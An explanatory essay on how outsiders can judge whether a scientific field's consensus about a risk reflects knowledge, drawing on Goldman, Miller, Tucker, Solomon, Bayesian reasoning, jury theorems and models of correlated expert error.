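# How to judge whether a scientific field's consensus on a risk can be trusted

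## What it means for a field to agree about a risk

A scientific consensus is very wide acceptance of a claim among the researchers who study it. People outside the field often rely on it. Judges, for example, use it to decide between rival expert witnesses. The US National Institutes of Health and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, publish consensus statements to give authoritative answers to disputed questions. Hardly anyone who acts on these statements can check the science behind them. In this report, an outsider is someone in that position, such as a minister deciding on flood defences or a physicist reading about nutrition.

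Outsiders usually do well to accept a field's consensus. But researchers sometimes agree because they share a prejudice or are defending their profession against a rival one, and to an outsider this can look just like agreement based on evidence. The problem is worst with risks, because people have to heed or ignore a warning before anyone knows the outcome.

### How wide is wide enough

Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, argued in 2003 that experts have a consensus only when none of them dissents. Boaz Miller rejects this in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, using AIDS as a counterexample. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but nearly all their colleagues regard the denial as groundless, universities teach the HIV explanation as fact, and doctors base treatment and prevention on it. It would be odd to call the question open because of these few dissenters. Miller's criteria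 for consensus, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, are that institutions have adopted the view and that dissent from it is marginal.

Tucker may not have meant his demand so strictly. Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes a much looser standard from Tucker's book *Our Knowledge of the Past*: "It does not matter if some do not agree to a set of beliefs", provided that the people who agree are varied and the dissenters are alike enough for a particular bias to explain their dissent. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, avoids the confusion by using "unanimity" for complete agreement and "consensus" for something close to Miller's sense. Miller's sense is also more practical, because if a single dissenter could end a consensus, anyone who wanted to delay action on a risk would need to find only one.

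Acceptance is weaker than belief. On Miller's account, a person accepts a claim by taking it for granted in their reasoning, and a group accepts a claim when its members jointly let it stand as the group's position. Eighteenth-century researchers who worked with caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, all reasoned with it, although some thought it was real and others treated it as a convenient device. So an outsider who knows what a field accepts does not necessarily know what each member believes, and members may accept a claim for practical reasons.

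The claim also does not have to be exactly true. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but engineers still use it to design bridges because it is accurate at low speeds. Miller therefore counts a consensus as knowledge-based when the best explanation of the agreement is that the members know the claim to be at least approximately true.

### Hazard, size and priority

"The experts agree about this risk" can mean at least three things. They may agree that a hazard exists, meaning that something can do harm. They may agree on how large the harm is likely to be. Or they may agree on its priority, meaning how much attention or money should go to it rather than to other uses.

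The classification of processed meat shows that strong evidence of a risk does not imply a large risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), places processed meat in Group 1, the same category as tobacco smoking. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* explains that the categories grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a given exposure. The shared category therefore does not mean that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes, though many people would read it that way. Red meat is one category lower because the evidence against it is less definite, and that ranking alone does not indicate how much harm it does.

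Smoking increases cancer risk far more than eating processed meat does. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about 20-fold, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, while each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily is associated with an 18% higher risk of colorectal cancer. If 5 people in 100 would otherwise develop colorectal cancer over a lifetime, an 18% increase brings the number to about 6, according to Clínic Barcelona's *Processed meat and cancer. What does the scientific classification actually say?* Estimates from 2012 attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

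Even those death counts don't settle whether a health ministry should act on meat or tobacco first. IARC makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*. To rank the two, the ministry would also need to know what each campaign would cost, how many people would change their habits, and how much it objects to interfering with what people eat. Toxicologists and epidemiologists have no special authority on whether such interference is acceptable.

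People can agree that a danger deserves action before they agree that it is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aircraft engine that may or may not have a serious defect. Delaying the flight doesn't require proof of the defect. The entry distinguishes deciding which statements to accept as science from deciding what to do in the meantime. Strict standards of proof suit the first decision, but meeting them can take far too long for the second.

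### Expected impact

The word "risk" is slippery even among specialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common technical senses, among them an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, and its probability. The sense that has become standard in many disciplines multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. It entered risk analysis through WASH-1400, an American study of nuclear reactor safety from 1975. "Expected impact" is a clearer name for this quantity, and it leaves "risk" free for the everyday meaning, a situation in which something bad may or may not happen. When several outcomes are possible, the expected impact is the sum over all of them,

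$$E = \sum_i p_i h_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of an outcome and $h_i$ the harm it would do.

Suppose two engineers inspect a dam and agree that it will fail within a few decades unless someone repairs it. They also agree on what could follow. If the dam gives way slowly, people will get out of the valley and 10 will die; if it bursts, 100,000 will die. Their only disagreement is about the chance that the failure will be a burst, which Ames puts at 1 in 100 and Brandt at 1 in 1,000. In expected deaths:

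- Ames: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ 1,010
- Brandt: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 100,000 ≈ 110

Both engineers could honestly sign a statement that the dam is unsafe and that its failure will almost certainly kill few people. But their estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of about nine, because more than nine-tenths of each estimate comes from a burst, which both think unlikely.

Suppose the repair costs as much as a vaccination programme that would save 500 lives. The money should go to the dam if Ames's figures are right, and to the vaccines if Brandt's are. A funder who had heard only that the engineers agree would not know that their disagreement determines where the money should go.

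People care about more than the expected impact of a risk, which treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths as equal to 100 certain deaths. Several philosophers have criticised the technical definitions of risk as too narrow. Expected impact is still useful because experts have to state both the probability and the harm, which they don't do when they say only that they "are concerned".

### The outsider's problem

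An outsider may be unable to judge any of these numbers. Alvin Goldman set out the standard philosophical version of this problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two putative experts contradict each other, and either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust those opinions enough to decide between them. Much of what each expert offers in support is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people without the training can't tell whether it is true. Goldman asks whether the novice can still be justified in trusting one expert over the other. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks much the same question about telling a real doctor from a pretender.

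Goldman's answer is that the novice must look for indirect signs, and he discusses five:

- how the experts' arguments fare against each other
- how many other experts agree
- what third parties, including those who award credentials, think of the experts' competence
- what interests or biases might colour their claims
- how often they have been right before

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. A polished debater can seem better informed than he is. Agreement among many experts adds little if they are all repeating one authority. Goldman thinks a track record may be the novice's best evidence, but a juror can't leave the courtroom to compile one. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

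An outsider who faces a whole field in agreement is worse off than Goldman's novice in one respect, because there may be no rival experts to compare. Goldman warns that if most members of a discipline share a bias, the colleagues who corroborate a claim and the senior figures who vouch for those colleagues probably share it too. He adds that a research community competing for funds might habitually exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders.

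The alternative is to study the issue itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to this literature, agrees with Goldman and his successors that this is extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a large advantage over everyone else. Its title recommends giving up the problem, but that is hard for a minister who has to settle a flood budget and will end up trusting somebody on some grounds.

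### Reliable and dysfunctional fields

The indirect signs should help an outsider judge whether experts would still have agreed if the claim had been false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. A disciple's agreement adds no evidence, because the disciple would have agreed even if the guru were wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", meaning someone who is just as likely to follow another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true.

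A field is reliable on a question if its members probably would not have agreed on the claim if it were false, and if its procedures would expose any error that slipped through. It is dysfunctional if they probably would have agreed anyway, or if its procedures would miss the error. Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko is a clear example of dysfunction. Biologists who did not support his theory of adaptation risked the Gulag, so their agreement was not evidence for the theory. Because the definition applies to each question separately, a field can be reliable on whether a hazard exists and dysfunctional on how large it is.

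A field can reach an agreement that is not knowledge without terror, or even dishonesty. Miller describes two ways this can happen. In a non-cognitive consensus, experts knowingly agree on more than they know. They may think the public needs to hear one voice, fear for their standing, or want funds, and they would have agreed whether or not the view was true. Miller's example is a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences, in which geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. In what he calls epistemic misfortune, the researchers are sincere, but something keeps misleading them, such as a prejudice they all share, and they have little or no chance of correcting the mistake unaided. Someone can therefore call such a field dysfunctional because of its output without accusing anyone of bad faith.

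Miller also counts misleading evidence as a source of epistemic misfortune. A good field can follow such evidence to a false conclusion, but it will probably find its mistake if researchers keep running tests that could show the accepted view to be wrong, and consider contrary results. If nobody runs such tests, or nobody can publish them, the error can last, and the field has a deeper problem than an honest mistake. An outsider may not be able to tell the two cases apart when the error is first made.

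A dysfunctional field will sometimes be right about a risk by luck, so one vindicated warning does not show that a field is sound. Someone with no reason to suspect a stopped watch may likewise happen to read the correct time from it. Philosophers call this veritic luck, meaning that the belief is true but the same way of forming it could easily have produced a false one. One lucky result does not show that a field is dysfunctional either, because a researcher in a healthy field can also reach a true conclusion from a faulty instrument. Colleagues in a healthy field who check the result with other instruments will find the fault.

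Miller judges whether an agreement is based on knowledge by ruling out other explanations. Squeaking in the kitchen, chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard are best explained by a mouse. Similarly, an agreement is probably based on knowledge when luck, misfortune and non-cognitive motives are all poor explanations for it. He proposes three conditions for ruling these out: shared standards, varied lines of evidence, and a socially diverse community. He claims only that meeting them makes knowledge likely.

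Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, points to many episodes in which science progressed without consensus. Researchers who still disagree about a new hazard may be doing what they should, though outsiders have no consensus to rely on in the meantime. Early agreement is arguably more worrying. Miller warns that a mixture of scientific and non-scientific pressures can produce a consensus prematurely, and that courts and policymakers may then defer to it when they should not.

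### Wrong in either direction

Dysfunctional fields sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes, under industry's influence, overlook real risks. People tend to picture only one of these failures, depending on their politics. Dellsén gives an example of each kind of error from outside the study of risk. French physicists widely accepted René Blondlot's N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist, and geologists in the early twentieth century rejected continental drift, which is real.

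The usual standards of statistical significance guard against announcing an effect that is not there, but they do much less to prevent researchers from missing a real one. Miller's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* describes the trade-off between these errors through Heather Douglas's study of research on dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Four studies examined the same slides of rat liver tissue and classified some of them differently, which led to different results about whether dioxin causes cancer. Douglas argues that the clear slides leave no room for choice, but that on a borderline slide a scientist has to decide which mistake would be worse. Which way a community leans on those slides will depend on whether it mostly fears cancer or needless regulation.

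If Brandt is right but the funder believes Ames, the funder repairs the dam and saves about 110 lives in expectation, when vaccines would have saved 500. Overstating the risk therefore means about 390 fewer lives saved. If Ames is right but the funder believes Brandt, the funder pays for vaccines and saves 500 lives, when the repair would have saved about 1,010, so understating the risk means about 510 fewer lives saved.

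## How much evidence agreement provides

An outsider who learns that experts agree on a claim should become more confident in it, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose a field studies 1,000 claims about possible hazards, half of them true, and reaches a consensus accepting 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It will then accept 300 true claims and 50 false ones, so about 86% of the claims it accepts are true. An outsider who gave one of these claims a 50% chance of being true should therefore raise that to about 86% on learning of the consensus.

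Now suppose the field would accept a false claim with probability 0.5. It would accept the same 300 true claims but also 250 false ones, so its agreement should raise the outsider's confidence in a claim from 50% to only about 55%.

In symbols, with $C$ for "a consensus forms", $T$ for "the claim is true" and $F$ for "the claim is false",

$$P(T \mid C) = \frac{P(C \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(C \mid T)\,P(T) + P(C \mid F)\,P(F)}.$$

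Dividing this by the matching expression for $P(F \mid C)$ gives a shorter form:

$$\frac{P(T \mid C)}{P(F \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C \mid F)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(F)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the consensus is if the claim is true than if it is false. It is 6 for the first field and 1.2 for the second. A ratio of 1 would mean the consensus carried no information.

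The starting probability matters too. A consensus in the better field would raise a claim's probability from 1% to only about 6%. A field's failure to agree is also evidence. In the better field, a claim that started at 50% falls to about 31% if no consensus forms, because the field would probably have accepted it if it were true. In the worse field, it falls only to 44%.

The probabilities above are invented, and nobody can look up the real ones. An outsider who has to guess them should put most of the effort into estimating the chance of a false consensus. In the first field, raising the chance of consensus if the claim is true from 0.6 to 1 would increase the likelihood ratio from 6 to 10, while lowering the chance of consensus if the claim is false from 0.1 to 0.01 would increase it to 60 and bring the claim's probability to 98%.

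### Many independent judges

The classic argument that a false consensus is improbable is that many people would all have to make the same mistake. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose that each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right one of two answers, and that their votes are independent, so that once the right answer is fixed, one person's vote doesn't help predict another's. Then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

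Montañez, Lay and Allen, in *A Castro Consensus* (2020), give a more extreme example with Bayes' rule. They start with a claim that has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true. Each of 500 people would have a 95% chance of endorsing it even if it were false, and there is only a 10% chance that all 500 would endorse it if it were true. If all 500 do endorse it, the claim has a 93% chance of being true.

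Such poor judges can together provide this much evidence because they judge independently. If 500 independent people unanimously endorse a true claim 10% of the time, each must endorse it with a probability of about 99.5%. Each endorsement is therefore only about 1.05 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, but multiplying the 500 ratios together gives about 14 billion. We could not multiply them like this if the people had copied one another.

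Real experts are rarely independent in Condorcet's sense. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that his theorem requires the votes to be linked only through the truth. Jurors and members of many expert panels also share a body of evidence. If that evidence misleads good reasoners in one case out of ten, a jury of a million will also be wrong in about one case out of ten.

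People who read the same evidence may still make separate mistakes, so the theorem's independence assumption may hold once that evidence is held fixed. But when the evidence is misleading, a competent reader will probably get the answer wrong, so the assumption that each person has a better-than-even chance of being right fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the idea that huge groups are infallible is "untenable".

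Even modest dependence greatly raises the chance that everyone is wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about 5 times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, all 14 are wrong about 5 times in 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about 150 times in 10,000.

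### The effective number of experts

Suppose an advertisement claims that four out of five dentists recommend sugarless gum. Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* notes that the dentists attended the same lectures, read the same studies and talk to each other, and that most may never have read a study about gum. Their recommendations may therefore provide less evidence than those of five dentists who had each looked into the matter independently.

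For numerical estimates there is a neat answer, which comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose $n$ experts each estimate a quantity, such as the number of deaths a flood would cause. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two experts' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of their estimates then has error variance

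$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}.$$

The average of $m$ independent experts would have error variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts,

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 experts provide as much evidence as 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. The first ten provide as much as 2.7, so the other 990 add only about 0.6 of an independent expert. The effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, however many experts there are.

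| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ceiling exists because each expert's error has a private part and a part that everyone shares. Averaging cancels the private parts but leaves the shared part, however many experts are added. At a correlation of 0.3, the shared part makes up 30% of the variance in each expert's error.

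*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between real experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. It also describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60.

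The formula needs the correlation between the managers' errors, and 0.60 is the correlation between their forecasts, so it would be a mistake to use it to conclude that the 13 managers were worth 1.6 people. Forecasts also resemble each other when they are right. Two perfect forecasters, for example, would agree completely and make no errors. Measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows those yet for a new risk.

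Where the answers are known, the effective number of independent judges can be surprisingly low. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI language models judged the same set of items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. This result does not show how correlated toxicologists' errors are.

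Someone assembling a panel might therefore gain more from an expert whose mistakes differ from the other members' than from one who is slightly more accurate. Broomell and Budescu credit Robin Hogarth with showing in 1978 that new members are more valuable if they lower the group's average correlation. But in Broomell and Budescu's model, random noise in experts' judgements also lowers the correlation between them, so a panel of careless people can look independent.

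The formula strictly applies to estimates of a quantity and is only a rough guide when experts say yes or no. A consensus of 1,000 experts can still be strong evidence, because three independent experts who are each very good may be all the evidence an outsider needs. But the outsider shouldn't treat the 1,000 signatures as 1,000 pieces of evidence.

### Goldman's condition and the value of criticism

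Goldman's example of a guru and his disciples is the extreme case. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so the whole sect provides only as much evidence as one person. According to Miller, Goldman holds that one expert's agreement with another adds weight only if the first is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman thinks this happens when the two experts reached their beliefs by at least partly causally independent routes, such as separate experiments.

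Bayes' rule makes the condition precise. If Yusuf endorses a claim and Xenia then agrees with him, the likelihood ratio for the two endorsements together is

$$\frac{P(Y \mid T)}{P(Y \mid F)} \times \frac{P(X \mid Y, T)}{P(X \mid Y, F)},$$

where $Y$ and $X$ stand for his endorsement and hers. Suppose Yusuf endorses true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.2. His word takes a claim from 50% to 80%. If Xenia always repeats what he says, the second fraction is 1/1 and the claim stays at 80%.

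But suppose that Xenia hears Yusuf's claim and tries to refute it. If the claim is true, she will fail and agree with probability 0.95. If it is false, she will find the flaw nine times out of ten, so she will agree with probability 0.1. The second fraction is now 9.5, and her agreement raises the claim's probability from 80% to about 97%. An independent expert exactly as good as Yusuf would have raised it only to 94%. Xenia's agreement is stronger evidence than the independent expert's, even though she would never have thought about the claim without Yusuf.

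This is the main difficulty Miller finds in Goldman's view. We normally think a conclusion is better supported after people have criticised each other's arguments, which is why organisations draft expert consensus statements. Goldman can accept part of this, because he counts a belief as partly independent if the person reflected critically on what they heard. But then "causal independence" is a poor name for what makes Xenia's agreement valuable, which is that she would probably have disagreed if Yusuf had been wrong.

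Miller's second objection is that large groups divide their work. A hydrologist estimates the biggest flood a valley will see in a century, and a structural engineer uses that estimate to calculate whether a dam will hold. The engineer depends entirely on the hydrologist's estimate, yet together they judge the dam better than either could alone. Miller cites evidence that large groups which divide their work do much better than small ones. He adds that people who work in isolation can reach the same conclusion for incompatible reasons, in which case their agreement may be a coincidence.

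David Coady's *When Experts Disagree* (2006) makes a different objection to the condition, arguing that a follower's agreement is not always worthless and that Goldman's formal case against it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A doctor who adopts a specialist's opinion without checking it has still chosen which specialist to follow, and she can probably choose better than her patient can. If many doctors separately choose the same specialist, the patient has learned something about the specialist. Coady grants that Goldman has identified a real phenomenon, which economists study as information cascades. Once a few people have visibly chosen, everyone after them may find it sensible to ignore their own evidence and follow.

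Montañez and colleagues simulated something close to a cascade. Each person sees how earlier people voted, and a parameter sets how much they follow those votes rather than their own judgement. In one run, each of 13 people has an even chance of endorsing a false claim if left alone. All 13 endorse it in about one in 8,000 trials if they ignore each other, but in about half of trials if they only follow each other. Montañez and colleagues conclude that dependence often makes a consensus meaningless.

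I think these models don't support such a broad conclusion. The simulated people influence each other only by conforming or by yielding to outside pressure, and nobody changes anyone's mind by finding a mistake. The results apply well to the dentists who recommend gum because other dentists do, but we can't learn much from them about a field full of people like Xenia.

But dividing the labour has a drawback. If the hydrologist's flood figure is wrong, everyone who used it is wrong, and their unanimous report will look the same as a sound one.

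### When unanimity lowers confidence

Even a very small chance of such a shared failure can limit how confident we should be. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate this effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. Drawing on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that the line-up is occasionally biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only one who matches the description, and that witnesses then pick him 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. Before any witness makes an identification, the suspect is assumed to have a 50% chance of being guilty.

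These assumptions give the following probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 23 | over 99.99% | 51% | 50% |

If 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability that the suspect is guilty peaks when five witnesses agree, and ten who agree are less convincing than three. If 1 in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 95%.

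Witnesses are bad at identifying culprits, so in a fair line-up all ten would pick a guilty man only about once in 700 tries. In a biased one, they would pick him about a third of the time. When all ten agree, bias therefore becomes a serious explanation even if it was very improbable at the start, and agreement in a biased line-up is not evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule under which the Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant if the judges condemned him unanimously.

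Unanimity among scientists is suspicious only when honest experts would often disagree. Suppose that, on a question with overwhelming evidence, competent experts in an honest field accept the true answer 99% of the time, while experts in a biased field would accept the favoured answer 90% of the time. Unanimity is then more probable in the honest field, and each further expert who agrees makes bias a less plausible explanation. The agreement among virologists that HIV causes AIDS is therefore no cause for concern. If 30 experts all gave the same answer to a hard question about the next century, on which honest people with little data would usually differ, an outsider would have more reason to ask what they have in common.

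The simple model also underestimates the evidence from biased fields, since it treats a biased line-up as completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues consider a faulty test that still responds a little to the truth, using the example of laboratory tests on a Roman pot. As positive results accumulate, confidence first rises, then falls as a fault becomes more likely, and eventually rises again, because even a poor test is informative if repeated enough times. Prejudiced researchers may likewise accept the evidence eventually, but an outsider who has to decide about a risk this year may not be able to wait.

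### Sharing results too soon

If dependence can be so damaging, perhaps scientists should talk to each other less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined this idea with computer models in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose between two methods, such as an old treatment known to cure half of patients and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.

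Bad luck early on can make everyone give up the new treatment. Even if it cures 55% of patients, a trial on ten patients has about a 26% chance of curing fewer than half. When all the scientists see every result, one unlucky run can discourage all of them, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist instead hears only from two neighbours in a ring, someone on the far side will probably keep using the new treatment for a while. Zollman found that the sparsely linked groups settled on the better option more often, but took longer.

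Zollman illustrates this with stomach ulcers in a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The idea was right, but it took about three decades to return. Zollman's models also show that disagreement can last too long. Scientists with very stubborn initial opinions can keep a group from settling too early, but if they are also poorly connected, the group may take a very long time to settle on the better option.

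*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tested how far the result depends on the numbers Zollman chose by varying the size of the group, the size of each trial and the difference between the two options. Limiting communication helped only in a small range of cases where learning was hard, with few scientists, small trials and options that were nearly equally good. Elsewhere the fully connected groups were about as accurate, and faster. Trial size matters because, with 1,000 patients instead of ten, the chance that the better treatment cures fewer than half falls below 1 in 1,000, so there are hardly any misleading results to spread.

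So these models give an outsider more reason to worry about quick agreement when a small community has only a few noisy studies of a slight effect, which is common in the early years of research on a hazard. They don't support a general rule that scientists should keep their results to themselves. If the danger is urgent, a slower, more accurate community may be worse than a faster one that is wrong a little more often.

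## Conditions under which knowledge explains the agreement

An outsider applying Bayes' rule to a consensus has to guess how likely the field would have been to agree if the claim were false. Philosophers have tried to reduce the guesswork by listing features of a community that would be hard to explain unless its members knew their subject. The lists differ, mostly because later authors found cases that earlier lists handled badly.

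### People with little in common

Tucker (2004), in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge*, treats knowledge as one possible explanation for agreement. He argues that it is the best explanation when the people who agree are uncoerced, heterogeneous and numerous enough.

Coercion can make scientists agree publicly, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. Lysenko rejected Mendelian genetics and claimed that crops pass on traits they acquire from their environment. The secret police arrested his most eminent opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and Vavilov died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and several of his critics recanted before the meeting ended, without any new experimental evidence. Most geneticists in Britain and the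 United States, whom Stalin could not imprison, continued to reject the theory, so an outsider could have detected the coercion by comparing countries.

Tucker calls a group that agrees "heterogeneous" when its members share no interest, ideology or chain of command that could account for their agreement. Miller explains this with Tucker's analogy to a controlled experiment. If the patients who recovered have nothing in common except a drug, the drug probably cured them. Tucker applies the idea to evolution in a passage that Godfrey reproduces. People who accept Darwin's theory include atheists and believers of many faiths. Nearly all creationists are American Protestants with a fundamentalist reading of the Bible, and how they read Genesis is enough to explain their agreement.

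Tucker wants large numbers because the members of a small group may be connected in ways that outsiders don't see. Four scientists who agree may be a professor, her assistant, a former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. He thinks that hundreds of people spread across countries, institutions and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of people are competent to judge a question, they may well be right, but Tucker says an outsider can't infer this from their agreement and has to follow their reasoning. This problem often arises with new hazards, which only a handful of people may have studied.

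### Biases that happen to line up

Miriam Solomon doubts that variety among the people is enough. In her book *Social Empiricism*, she calls anything that inclines a scientist towards a theory a "decision vector". Some are empirical, such as a successful prediction, while others, such as ideology or pride, are not. She argues from historical cases that a consensus often forms because unrelated non-empirical vectors happen to favour the same theory, even though a rival theory has successes of its own.

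Miller thinks this is why doctors believed for so long that excess acid causes stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist conducted the 1954 study that found no bacteria, and those who still suspected bacteria had much lower standing. Physiologists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies sold antacids that patients took for years, so they had little reason to promote a single course of antibiotics. These influences were largely independent, but all favoured the acid theory. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and then cured himself with antibiotics to try to overturn the consensus. He and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize for their work.

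The philosopher Paul Thagard does not accept this explanation. He argues that the bacterial theory was not very coherent until the mid-1980s. If he is right, researchers had reasonable grounds to reject it before then.

Tucker replies to Solomon that groups with different biases are too unlikely to all accept the same false claim by coincidence for this to be a worry. If the groups' biases are independent, the probability that all of them accept a claim is the product of their separate probabilities of accepting it. Six groups that each had a 70% chance of accepting a false claim would all accept it only about 12% of the time.

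Miller points out that this calculation concerns perfect agreement, which is improbable anyway. If 100 scientists each have a 95% chance of accepting a claim, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them will, but about a 99% chance that at least 90 will. Tucker has since granted that his argument works only against absolute agreement.

Miller adds that groups with views on many questions are almost bound to agree on some of them. Suppose five interest groups each lean towards yes or no at random on every question. The chance that all five lean the same way on a given question is 1 in 16, so over 100 questions it will happen about six times. An outsider who hears only about those six might think the groups agree because of what they know.

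Solomon's standard for a justified consensus is very strict. She thinks scientists should distribute themselves among theories in proportion to the theories' empirical success, so they should all accept one theory only when it has all the success. This is rare, and she regards lasting dissent as normal. Her standard is also hard for outsiders to use, because they would need to judge what each theory has successfully predicted or explained. But in *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, she says that agreement among experts can still be additional evidence for their conclusions, though it doesn't make those conclusions certain and its value depends on the experts' integrity as well as their knowledge.

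### Miller's three conditions

Miller accepts Solomon's objection to Tucker but tries to repair Tucker's account. Tucker cares about variety among people because different people tend to use different methods. They don't always, so Miller asks about the methods directly. He proposes three conditions that a community can meet to varying degrees.

The people who agree must first mean the same thing. Miller calls this social calibration, which requires them to share a formalism, a basic picture of what they are studying, and standards of evidence. This condition rules out agreement in words alone, which could be right only by luck. The consensus document of the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo probably fails it. According to a study by Halfon that Miller cites, the delegates left the meaning of terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" flexible, so people who disagreed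 could act as if they agreed. Similarly, a hundred toxicologists who sign a statement that a chemical is "of concern" may mean different things by that phrase.

Miller allows some disagreement about underlying questions. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all calculate with the same mathematics. He would credit them with knowledge only of what they all accept, the theory's empirical content.

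The second requirement is apparent consilience, which means that evidence from varied methods seems to agree and the community is not ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. Agreement across methods makes it less likely that a quirk of one technique has misled everyone. A biologist, for example, trusts a pattern more after seeing it through different kinds of microscope.

Radiologists lacked such variety in 1986, when radioactive fallout contaminated grazing land in Cumbria, in north-west England. They confidently predicted that caesium levels in the plants and lambs would soon fall, and were repeatedly wrong. Miller says their model came from observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically. In Cumbria's acid peat, the caesium stayed mobile and plants kept taking it up. Miller uses the episode to show that knowledge of one system may not carry over to another, but it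 also shows that a prediction can fail badly when all the evidence comes from one kind of soil.

Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because experts have no single accepted way to combine different kinds of evidence. Many medical researchers, for example, rank randomised trials above observational studies, but people who apply such rankings to the same body of evidence can still reach different conclusions because the result depends partly on each person's judgement.

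This is why Miller also requires social diversity. He imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no correlation, chemists find that smoke becomes less carcinogenic in open air, and the studies share no obvious flaw. Then it turns out that tobacco companies helped fund all of them. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement at least as well as knowledge does. Miller would trust the consensus more if it included publicly funded researchers, people without financial ties to the industry, and both smokers and non-smokers.

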